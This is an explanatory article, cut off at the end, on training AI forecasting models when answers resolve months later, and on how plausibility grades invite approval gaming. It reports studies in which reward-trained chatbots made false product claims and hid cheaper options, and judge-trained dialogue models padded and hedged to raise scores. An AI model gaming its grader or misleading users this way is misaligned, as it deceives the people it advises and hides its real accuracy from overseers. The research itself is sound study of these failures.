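# Training AI on forecasts and other tasks whose answers arrive months later

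## Tasks with late answers and how training grades them

A delayed-resolution task is one whose correct answer becomes known only weeks, months or years after a model has answered. Examples include forecasting an election, choosing a share to buy, and predicting what a new law will do. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have a good reason to train on these tasks, because the correct answers come from later events and nobody has to write them. But training works by scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model based on the scores, which are normally needed within minutes or hours. A score given before the event can't depend on what happened, so it has to depend on something else, most obviously how convincing the answer looks.

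### Forecasts, investment calls and policy predictions

The *resolution* of a question is both the moment when it gets its true answer and the rule that determines that answer. The *horizon* is the time between the forecast and the resolution. For example, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and AI programs ("bots"), asked entrants in spring 2026 to forecast the average US price of regular gasoline in April. The question resolved at $4.103 a gallon, based on figures from the US Energy Information Administration. Another question, with a yes-or-no answer, asked whether OpenAI would file the registration statement for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. Even professional question writers can't always make questions resolve cleanly, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in that tournament.

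An investment call needs a more elaborate rule. Suppose the advice is to buy a company's shares at the close of trading on 3 August 2026 and sell them at the close on 2 November. Judging that advice requires a comparison, since almost any share looks like a good choice in a rising market. A workable rule would count the call as right if the shares, with dividends added and trading costs deducted, return more between those dates than the S&P 500 index. Unlike an election, a share has a new price every trading day that serves as a partial result, but a share that is down at the end of August can still be ahead in November.

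Predictions of a policy's effects are awkward to grade. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how defunding the police would affect crime rates, compared with holding funding constant. One could make this resolvable by asking whether, if a city cuts its police budget by a tenth in October, it will record more burglaries over the following twelve months than over the previous twelve. If the cut goes through, the city's crime statistics answer the question. If it doesn't, the question is void.

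But the burglary count doesn't show whether the cut *caused* the change, which is what the city council cares about. In an example from Alexander, a forecaster correctly says that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The reason may be that a bad economy in 2026 both causes the Democrats to win and continues into the next year, so the correct forecast doesn't show whether voting for them does any harm. Since only one version of 2027 ever happens, the causal question may have no resolution date.

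### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning is the kind of training at issue here. For a language model it repeats three steps:

1. The model receives a question and writes an answer, usually several different ones, since chance plays a part in what it writes.
2. A grader gives each answer a number, the *reward*.
3. The training software changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

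The next batch of questions then goes to the changed model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model this way. The model wrote four answers to each question, and the software compared each answer's reward with the average of the four. Each update used 32 questions, so one pass through the 5,120 training questions took 160 updates.

Step 3 changes the weights using only the reward, whether or not the answer is true, so what the model learns depends on how the grader determines that reward. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final result with the known one, and in programming, it can run the model's code against a set of tests. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers often use a *reward model*, a second model that estimates how highly a person would rate an answer. It is typically trained on many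 human ratings and returns a score in seconds.

A reward model can catch an arithmetic slip or a neglected poll in a forecast, but it has no information about how the event turned out. As Turtel and colleagues point out, a model acting as judge re-evaluates the same information that the forecaster had, and its biases can pass into the reward. A grader that waits for the event can use the outcome as evidence, which the forecaster could not.

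Waiting for answers during training is slow because the updates come one after another, each starting from the weights that the last one left, so the waits add up. If each of those 160 updates had waited three months for new questions to resolve, the run would have lasted 40 years. A developer could instead ask all 5,120 questions on one day and wait only once, but then most of the updates would use forecasts from an outdated version of the model. Turtel and colleagues avoided the wait by replay, which means training on questions that had already resolved while showing the model only what was known when each question was asked.

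Ordinary training software is also built for rewards that arrive quickly. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to modify theirs to train on live questions with a one-day horizon. The modified software stores the forecasts that the model makes at eight one evening, looks up the outcomes the next evening, and then fills in the rewards.

### A question asked in August

Suppose a developer starts a four-week training run on 3 August 2026, and one of the first day's questions is whether the Democrat Josh Turek will win Iowa's US Senate seat on 3 November. The model answers in a minute or two. The run ends on 30 August, but the votes aren't counted until about nine weeks later. By then, the developer may well have released the model and started training another.

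Here is what the developer could use as a reward, and when.

| Grade | Earliest date | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by a person or a reward model | 3 August | How good the answer looks |
| Rubric score | 3 August | How well the reasoning and research meet a checklist |
| Market price or other people's forecasts | 3 August | How close the model's probability is to theirs |
| A later forecast of the same event | Mid-August | How close the model's probability is to the newer one |
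| Outcomes of other questions | August | Results of past questions, or of new ones that resolve during the run |
| Outcome of the Iowa question | 3 November | Who won |

The ratings at the top of the table are *plausibility grades*, which are rewards that a person or model gives before resolution by judging how good the answer looks. Rubric scores are mostly plausibility grades too, since a forecast can meet every item on a checklist and still be wrong. Han and colleagues describe a live forecasting system from the company UniPat AI that trains on such rubric scores, and they object that this leaves a gap between the training signal and the real aim of prediction. An *outcome grade* is a reward computed from what happened. The developer can't have one for the Iowa question until November.

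By the end of the run, the share bought on 3 August will have four weeks of returns. The developer could reward those, but that would train the model to pick shares for a month instead of a quarter. The police question will have no results to reward by then, because the council votes in October and the burglary count takes another year.

Plausibility grades tend to favor good reasoning, but they can also reward bad reasoning that looks good, and training reinforces whatever raises the grade. *Approval gaming* means raising the grader's approval in ways that do not make the answer more accurate or useful. A forecast might gain marks for a confident tone, a long list of sources irrelevant to the probability, or a tidy story about why one side must win. If graders score such answers higher, step 3 makes them more common, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

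In *Recursive forecasting*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun imagines how this could look from outside. In August 2032, a fictional model called Requiem has an excellent record at horizons of up to a month. Asked about a presidential election three months away, it gives an answer more polished than its usual dry, hedged ones. Its reasoning turns out to be wrong, even about intermediate events that its record suggests it should have predicted. In the story, this happens because training used real outcomes to grade only forecasts that resolved within about a month, and relied on a reward model's immediate judgment for everything longer. Requiem could make a good three-month forecast, but its training never rewarded it for doing so. The story is not evidence about real models, but the August calendar makes the same split in grading tempting.

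### Scoring a forecast once the answer is in

In November the grading is easy. The usual formula is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares two sets of forecasts from the day before the vote. One came from the company's "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and the other from prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on events. In the Iowa race, the superforecasters gave Turek a 52% chance of winning, and Polymarket gave 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters' score is (0.52 − 1)² = 0.2304 and Polymarket's is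 (0.43 − 1)² = 0.3249. If Turek had lost, the scores would have been 0.2704 and 0.1849, and Polymarket would have had the better score.

A nine-point difference in probability on a near coin-toss is weak evidence of who forecasts better, so people average scores over many questions. Across 16 Senate races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Sixteen races is still a small sample, and Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts. The averages also assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was too close to call and the ranked-choice count was not due until 18 November. A developer could therefore still have lacked an outcome to grade a forecast against the day after the election.

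To turn the Brier score into a reward, a developer negates it, so that a smaller error earns a higher reward. The score is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. It is calculated only from the forecast probability and the outcome, so the prose around the forecast doesn't affect the grade.

### How good AI forecasters are now

AI forecasters have improved so quickly that the best are now hard to distinguish from the best human forecasters in accuracy, at least on contest questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the latest Metaculus tournament, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. Metaculus calculates the score as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams'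 probabilities, so this gap is about the difference between assigning 50% and 49.87% to what actually happened. The gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than nine out of ten tournaments.

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had a significant lead of 20.03 points over the bots. By spring 2026 it had shrunk to 1.25 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer tournament. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season by Wilson's count.

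ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI (one-sided p = 0.41), followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since, a method it says grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding, reporting that language models have not equalled the company's superforecasters in its client work. It concedes that the sample is small, and the company has an obvious stake in the answer.

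Some forecasters without that particular stake have come round. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year before that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now considers them close. In late August AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots. (de Neufville works with Preseen, a firm that makes such agents.)

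Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind that policy advice needs, than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but a proper benchmark was some months away.

All of these contests need questions that resolve soon, for much the same reason that training does. Questions in the spring tournament opened from 7 January and resolved by the end of May. Metaculus began posting questions for the summer tournament on 18 May and planned to stop a few weeks before 1 September. It also runs a smaller automated series in two-week rounds. On ForecastBench, a new system typically gets a preliminary ranking after about ten days and joins the main leaderboard after 50 days.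 The parity results therefore come mostly from forecasts made days to a few months ahead. They are good evidence that a model could make useful forecasts over those periods, but much weaker evidence about its forecasts for a five-year investment or the effects of a law over a decade, where few forecasters of any kind have a record to check.

A developer who trains a model on questions that resolve months later still has to assign rewards before the run ends. Do those rewards have to depend on how plausible the model's answers look?

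## What graders reward before the outcome is known

Plausibility grades would be good enough for training if the forecasts that looked best were also the most accurate. Researchers can check this in forecasting tournaments, where entrants often write a short explanation, or *rationale*, for each probability, and the probability can be scored once the outcome is known. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared rationales with results in two large collections of human forecasts. Readers' approval of a rationale was almost unrelated to the forecast's accuracy in the first collection and weakly related to it in the second.

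### What readers liked in 5,190 rationales

The first collection comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the last season, the organizers showed some of the rationales, without the accompanying probabilities, to forecasters on a parallel platform who had already forecast the same questions. These forecasters rated the usefulness of each rationale from 1 to 5. The rating scale referred to a checklist from the tournament's training course, which told forecasters to look for comparable past cases, use statistical models and identify the key players, among other things.

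Karvetski and colleagues kept rationales from yes-or-no questions if the rationale had at least ten words and three ratings, which left 5,190 rationales with 58,104 ratings. To measure accuracy, they compared each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts other people had made just before it, so that forecasters wouldn't look skilled just for answering easy questions. They subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from the median's. If the median was 30%, the forecaster said 20%, and the event didn't happen, the scores would be 0.09 for the median and 0.04 for the forecaster, who would have beaten the crowd by 0.05.

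Longer rationales tended to get higher ratings. The correlation between a rationale's average rating and its length, measured as the square root of its word count, was 0.62. Forecast accuracy had almost no correlation with either rating (0.07) or length (−0.03).

The readers mostly liked features that tend to go with accuracy, such as verifiable facts and attention to the question's deadline, and disliked ones that tend to go with error, such as vague generalities and gut feeling. But they misjudged how much each feature should count. Karvetski and colleagues fitted two regressions to the same 51 features of each rationale, one to predict its rating and the other to predict the accuracy of its forecast. Length had the largest weight in the ratings and a small negative weight for accuracy. "Extreme Confidence" (writing that something will or won't happen, or is nearly certain) had the largest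 weight for accuracy, a negative one, but a weight close to zero in the ratings. A long rationale that overstated its certainty could therefore be rated highly.

Part of the weak correlation comes from the set-up. The readers judged usefulness and use of a checklist, and nobody asked them to estimate accuracy. They also couldn't see the forecast probability, so they couldn't tell when a forecaster had written a good analysis but given 60% to an event that deserved 90%. A grader in a training run would normally see the probability and might do better.

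A single outcome is also a noisy test of a forecast, as in the Iowa race. In a related sample from the same tournament, a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single new forecast. The readers' correlation of 0.07 is poor but not absurd, since it is about half of that.

Averaging removes much of this noise. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales each, a forecaster's average rating correlated at 0.40 with their accuracy over the season. Someone hiring a forecaster could therefore learn a fair amount by having people rate many rationales from each candidate.

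It is less clear how much this helps with training. Rewards go to individual answers, and the method Turtel and colleagues used compares four answers by the same model to the same question. That comparison doesn't include differences between strong and weak forecasters, which presumably account for much of the 0.40. On the other hand, a training run adds up the effects of thousands of rewards, so random errors in the grades tend to cancel, although a consistent preference for longer answers does not.

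### Sixty markers scored by a language model

Karvetski and colleagues developed an alternative to the human ratings, a set of sixty reasoning patterns called *Explanation Quality Markers*. Each pattern has a definition in plain English, and most have a prediction of whether they should go with better or worse forecasts. For example, "Statistical Reasoning" covers looking at past occurrences to work out how often such events happen, and "Simplification Bias" covers reducing a complicated situation to a simple one.

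The scoring works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o in most of the tests, receives the question, the resolution rules, the forecaster's probability, the rationale and all sixty definitions.
2. It gives each marker a 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present).
3. A regression combines the scores into one number, using weights that best predicted accuracy on other forecasts.

On 20 December 2013, one forecaster in the tournament gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster's rationale was that time was running out and that Kim had not signaled willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. The first point fits the marker "Timing", which covers using the time left before resolution. Scoring all 55,463 rationales in the main sample cost about $400.

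Among the rationales that people had rated, the combined marker score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, compared with 0.07 for the ratings. But the marker score had two advantages. First, GPT-4o saw the forecast probability, unlike the raters. It needed the probability to judge whether the forecast and rationale agreed, which was the marker with the largest positive weight in the main sample. Second, the regression had learned its weights from the outcomes of earlier seasons, while the raters had no comparable results from which they could learn to give length less weight.

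In the second collection, unlike the first, readers' ratings correlated slightly better with the accuracy of individual forecasts than the markers did. This collection comes from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on 24 questions that resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Participants gave ranges for a quantity instead of probabilities, and readers rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Here are the correlations with accuracy in both collections.

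| Collection | Grade | Individual forecasts | Averages per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, final season | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Tournament, final season | Markers | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 2025 experiment | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 2025 experiment | Markers | 0.16 | 0.46 |

(The difference between 0.40 and 0.50 is not statistically significant, with p = 0.097.)

Ratings of whether a rationale helps with a forecast may track accuracy better than ratings of whether it follows a checklist, but this is a guess, because the questions, the forecasters and the form of the forecasts also changed. Graders still favored longer rationales. In the 2025 experiment, length correlated with the ratings more strongly than any other single factor, at 0.53.

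Both kinds of grade are better at identifying bad work than at distinguishing good work from the best. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the main tournament sample into nine equal groups by marker score. From the lowest group to the highest within each third, average accuracy improved by 0.09 Brier points in the bottom third, but by only 0.01 in the middle third and 0.02 in the top third. The tournament's human ratings helped somewhat to predict accuracy in their bottom third, but not above it. In the 2025 experiment, the ratings also separated forecasts in the middle and at the top, but most of the gain was again at the bottom.

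A grade that catches guesswork and muddled reasoning could improve a poor forecaster, but a developer would now be training a stronger one. The best AI systems already forecast about as well as professionals on contest questions, so most of their answers would probably fall in the range where these grades carry little information. The same problem appeared in the tournament data, where the median forecast on a question barely improved when the researchers kept only the ten or twenty highest-graded forecasts out of thirty.

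Karvetski and colleagues report no test of the markers as a training reward, and the closest evidence in their paper is an experiment on people. The tournament's organizers had randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on probability, which covered comparable past cases, averaging several estimates, and errors such as overconfidence. The researchers compared 214 newcomers who had this training with 199 who did not. The trained group scored higher on five markers, including "Statistical Reasoning" and "Fact Based", even after the researchers adjusted for its longer rationales. The two groups' accuracy was almost identical (p = 0.89).

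With 413 people, the comparison could have missed a small benefit. Still, it shows that people can learn to reason in ways that score well without forecasting noticeably better. None of them was trying to raise a marker score, whereas training an AI on the markers would favor any text that raised that score.

The scores also depend on how the developer asks for them. When GPT-4o judged one marker at a time instead of all sixty together, only about 60% of its scores stayed the same on a sample of 500 rationales. When it judged only the marker for a mismatch between forecast and rationale, it rated that marker "clearly present" in 497 of the 500.

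### Confidence and the advisor experiments

The tournament's readers did not mark down extreme confidence, and in some experiments on advice, people preferred it. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisors' judgments of how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, so the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. Price and Stone attribute this to a *confidence heuristic*, in which people assume that a more confident advisor knows more and makes more correct judgments.

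Suppose two advisors each assess the same ten stocks, six of which then rise. One gives every stock a 60% chance of rising and the other gives every stock 90%. Both leaned the right way on six of the ten, so they would tie on a count of correct calls. Their average Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.33, a large difference in favor of the cautious advisor, but no one can calculate those scores until the outcomes are known.

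Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, studied how people judge confident advisors when they can and can't check the advisors' accuracy. In the first study, confidence helped accurate advisors, but advisors who were confident and wrong received low credibility ratings. In the second, feedback on accuracy was either unavailable or costly, and confident advisors were influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying data on an advisor's past performance when the advisor was more confident.

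A grader scoring an August forecast of a November election is in the same position as those who had no feedback. The second result suggests that graders who can look up a claim before scoring may also scrutinize confident answers less.

People can dislike an advisor who sounds unsure and still accept advice that states a numerical probability. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes experiments that Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons published in 2018, in which participants received advice on the results of sports games. The experiments varied the advisor's manner separately from the content of the advice. Participants gave lower ratings to advisors who began with "I am not sure, but". A statement such as "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" did at least as well as a flat prediction of a Cubs win. The exception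 was "probably", which participants disliked hearing from an advisor who otherwise seemed confident.

In 2023 the same researchers tested whether people act on such advice. In Gaertig and Simmons's *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports scores, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human advisor. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it included a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Information about the advisor's past performance did not change this.

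These findings can be reconciled. Gaertig and Simmons mostly tested whether stating uncertainty at all puts people off, and found that it doesn't. Price and Stone tested which of two probabilistic advisors people prefer, and found that they chose the one who gave more extreme probabilities. So a model could please graders like these without claiming certainty. It could state a probability in a confident tone, which need not affect accuracy, or push the probability further from 50% than the evidence supports, which usually makes the forecast worse. However, the participants were choosing advice or rating advisors in experiments, and a developer could train its graders to resist both effects.

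### When the judge is a language model

In training, the grader is often a model instead of a person, and its scores may agree closely with human ones. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested this on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives language models the same news sources and market prices and asks them to forecast events from the prediction market Kalshi. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on five points:

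- choice of sources
- evidence taken from them
- how the evidence was combined
- treatment of uncertainty
- the step from the reasoning to the final probability

Human raters then scored 170 randomly selected predictions using the same rubric, without knowing which model had made them or how the judge model had scored them. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the item. On every item, more than 94% of the human scores were within one point of the judge's.

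Those figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Two graders who ignored the text and tossed a coin to choose between 3 and 4 would differ by half a point on average, and never by more than one point. The real scores were more spread out, so the judge and the raters probably did respond to the same things in the text. But Yang and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two sets of scores, which would show how closely they agreed about which answers were better.

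Even perfect agreement between graders would not show that their grades track accuracy. Two graders who both scored rationales by word count would always agree, but in the IARPA tournament their scores would have been almost unrelated to accuracy. Graders who read the same text with the same checklist can easily share a bias, and a judge trained on human ratings may copy the raters' bias.

The tournament ratings show how far apart agreement and accuracy can be. Individual readers disagreed a lot. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.24, and the average correlation between two readers was 0.33. It would be natural to blame this disagreement for the ratings' poor record. But each rationale had about 11 ratings, and averaging makes a grade more stable. The standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, is:

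reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between two raters' scores. With k = 11 and r = 0.33, the result is about 0.84, which is roughly the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate panels of 11 raters. The panels would largely agree on which rationales were best, but each panel's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.07 with accuracy, and adding more raters would hardly raise it.

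Prophet Arena has outcomes to compare with the judge's scores. Of the 11 model versions whose reasoning the judge scored, the three with the lowest average scores (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 4) also had the three worst Brier scores. Among the other eight, the two rankings matched less closely. The judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.73 and Grok 4 3.48, yet Grok 4 had the slightly better Brier score, 0.189 against 0.193, a gap well within the margin of error. So the judge could identify weak forecasters from their average scores, much as the tournament's readers could. This may be only because more capable models both write better analyses and make better forecasts, in which case a model could improve its writing without improving its forecasts.

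Yang and colleagues also ran a small test comparing forecasts from an ordinary prompt with forecasts from one that made the models structure their reasoning so the judge could score it. The Brier scores changed by less than 0.02 for every model, improving for some and worsening for others, and the researchers concluded that the extra structure had not meaningfully improved the predictions.

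## What a model learns from plausibility grades

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to the same forecasting question, a reader rates them all, and a developer keeps the one with the highest rating. As a rough estimate from the correlations that Karvetski and colleagues measured among human forecasters, that answer is likely to be much longer than the average one and hardly any more accurate.

### Keeping the best of 16 answers

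The estimate assumes that ratings, length and accuracy all follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and that the correlations are the same among one model's answers as they were among people's. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Any other quality of the chosen answer then rises in proportion to its correlation with the rating:

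expected gain = correlation with the rating × 1.77

Length had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, so choosing by rating raises it by 1.10 standard deviations, making the answer longer than about 86% of the others. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.07, so it rises by 0.12 standard deviations, to about the 55th percentile. The score that GPT-4o's markers produced was a better guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.19 over the full tournament sample. Choosing by that score would raise accuracy by 0.34 standard deviations, to about the 63rd percentile.

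Picking from a fixed set of answers in this way can't lower accuracy on average as long as the correlation is positive, but training can, because it changes what the model writes. If longer answers get higher ratings in the first round, the model writes longer answers in the second, and the longest of those may again get the highest ratings. After a few hundred updates, the text may be unlike anything in the tournament, whose forecasters were trying to be right and had little reason to pad their rationales. The 0.07 figure therefore can't be used to estimate the accuracy of text that training has shaped to raise the rating.

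*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias (toward wordy or flattering answers, for example), and random noise. Training can raise the score by increasing the bias alone.

### When polish is cheaper than accuracy

The tournament correlations also allow a rough comparison of how much length and accuracy affect ratings. If they were the only causes of a high rating, an extra standard deviation of length would add about 0.62 standard deviations to the rating, and an extra standard deviation of accuracy would add about 0.09. Training would therefore favor length unless accuracy were about seven times easier to increase. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the measured accuracy of a single forecast is mostly luck, which skill can't improve. But a model can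 add a paragraph much more easily than it can improve its understanding of Iowa politics.

Accuracy can be easy to improve at first. A model that misreads deadlines or ignores obvious polls can stop doing so, and a competent grader will notice. Once the model has fixed the errors that graders can see, it can only become more accurate by using evidence or judgment that graders don't recognize, while better presentation still raises its grade. I would expect approval gaming to take over at that point, and it would be hidden from anyone watching the grades because they would keep rising.

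A longer horizon probably makes that point come sooner. Yang and colleagues found that on Prophet Arena, forecasts from both language models and markets generally became more accurate as resolution approached and more information came in. The same research effort usually improves a forecast less when the outcome is further away. If new evidence justifies moving a forecast from probability p to probability q, the expected improvement in its Brier score is (q − p)². Suppose an hour of searching on the day before a parliamentary vote justifies moving from 60% to 95%, for an expected gain of 0.1225. A year before the vote, the same hour might justify moving only to 63%, for a gain of 0.0009. An hour spent making the answer more impressive would raise its grade about as much in either case.

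### A shopping advisor trained on customer satisfaction

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise customers on purchases, and measured both how satisfied the customers were and how well they did. In the main experiment, a customer considers three products, such as televisions, and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. The customer asks questions, buys one product or none, and rates the service from 1 to 5. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer.

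The measure of how well the customer did, called *true utility*, follows three rules:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

For training, the simulated customer compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the more satisfactory service. A reward model was trained on 10,000 such comparisons for each type of advice, and a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, was then trained against the reward model. Average satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility fell to −0.71, worse than if every customer had left without buying anything. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have made one.

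The chatbots had learned to make false claims. One customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution, and two of the three televisions had it. The chatbot recommended the third, at $1,010, and said it also had 8K resolution, although the table didn't specify its resolution. The customer bought it. Another chatbot told a customer that all three televisions could play 3D films, but the table confirmed this for only two.

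These chatbots had the right information, so training had changed what they reported, not the information available to them. A forecasting model could go wrong in the same way by finding evidence for a 55% forecast and then arguing persuasively for 80%.

Liang and colleagues also tried DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains the model on a fixed set of comparisons between answers. Their main method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), uses scores for new answers that the model writes during training. Satisfaction was about as high with DPO as with PPO, at 0.95, but utility fell less, to −0.51. This fits the idea that training does more damage when the model can move further from the answers people originally compared, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

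### Letting graders see what happens next

The remedy in the same paper is to postpone the rating until the evaluator has seen the consequences of the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated them:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
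3. The customer sees that result and then rates the service.

The simulated result must not depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still persuade a customer to buy the wrong television by claiming it has 8K resolution, but the customer will then find out that it doesn't and give a lower rating. With this change, the PPO chatbot's average utility rose from −0.71 to 0.18. Satisfaction, on the same scale as before, was 0.41.

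The researchers then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each participant went through one shopping scenario with one of the versions, rated it, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
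| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On the first rating, participants liked the two chatbots about equally. So a developer who relied on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave much better advice.

The remedy doesn't remove every incentive to mislead. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only one suitable model, at $950, and the customer bought it, although another suitable model cost $770. The simulation showed customers only how their own purchase turned out, so the chatbot could leave out a better option without lowering its rating.

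For forecasting, the bigger limit is the simulator. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact about an existing product, but to simulate the result of a Senate race, the world model has to forecast it. If Turek wins 30% of its simulated elections, a forecaster graded on those elections gets the best expected Brier score by saying 30%, even if the evidence supports 52%. Liang and colleagues found that a weaker simulator still helped, which is encouraging for shopping advice. Utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18 when the chatbot's own 7B model simulated the results. But a simulator can only remove the reward for misleading people, and can't supply the evidence that a real election would.

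### A judge that knew the right answer

Plausibility grades can fail even when the grader knows the answer. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, for example, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict the next line in everyday conversations between two people. For each conversation, the model wrote 16 candidate replies. A judge, another copy of the same model, compared each candidate with what the person had really said and scored whether it had the same meaning and whether it contained all the same information.

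The judge's scores rose throughout training. To check whether the predictions were improving, the researchers measured the log-probability the model gave the real reply (closer to zero is better). Two people also compared the model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and picked the more appropriate. The researchers trained other copies of the model to make the real replies more probable, without a judge.

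| Training | Log-probability of the real reply | Comparisons won against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores, no reasoning | −4.4 | None |
| Judge's scores, reasoning first | −10.2 | None |
| Real replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, reasoning first | −1.24 | 49.75% |

With natural logarithms, the fall from −3.56 to −10.2 means that the typical probability became more than 700 times smaller. Some fall was likely in any case, because training on scores tends to narrow a model's writing to a few successful styles, which makes all other text less probable. It is harder to explain the human comparisons this way, since the starting model won more than a third of them and the judge-trained models won none.

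Letting the model reason before it replied made the results worse when it was trained on the judge's grades and better when it was trained on the real replies. The reasoning seems to have helped the model produce whatever earned a high reward.

The judge-trained models wrote very long replies, repeated what the other speaker had just said, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. When Gandhi and colleagues added a reward based on length, the models developed other tricks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but the researchers didn't use it for training because of the cost, so it is unclear how long its grades would have stayed reliable during training.

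A forecasting model trained on plausibility grades could learn to cover every outcome instead of predicting one. Suppose a judge learns the election result and then scores how well each written analysis anticipated it. An analysis that describes every possible result in detail will always contain a good account of the right one, so it can score well without saying which result is likely. A Brier score prevents this because the forecaster has to commit to one probability.

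### A checklist that did improve forecasts

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, who trained a forecasting model on plausibility grades and made it more accurate. Their judge, the language model GLM-5.2, never saw an outcome. It scored the model's work on five things:

- its searches
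- its handling of evidence
- its inferences
- the basis for its probabilities
- the notes it kept

Each had three criteria worth 0 to 2 points. Serious faults such as invented facts replaced the whole score with −1.

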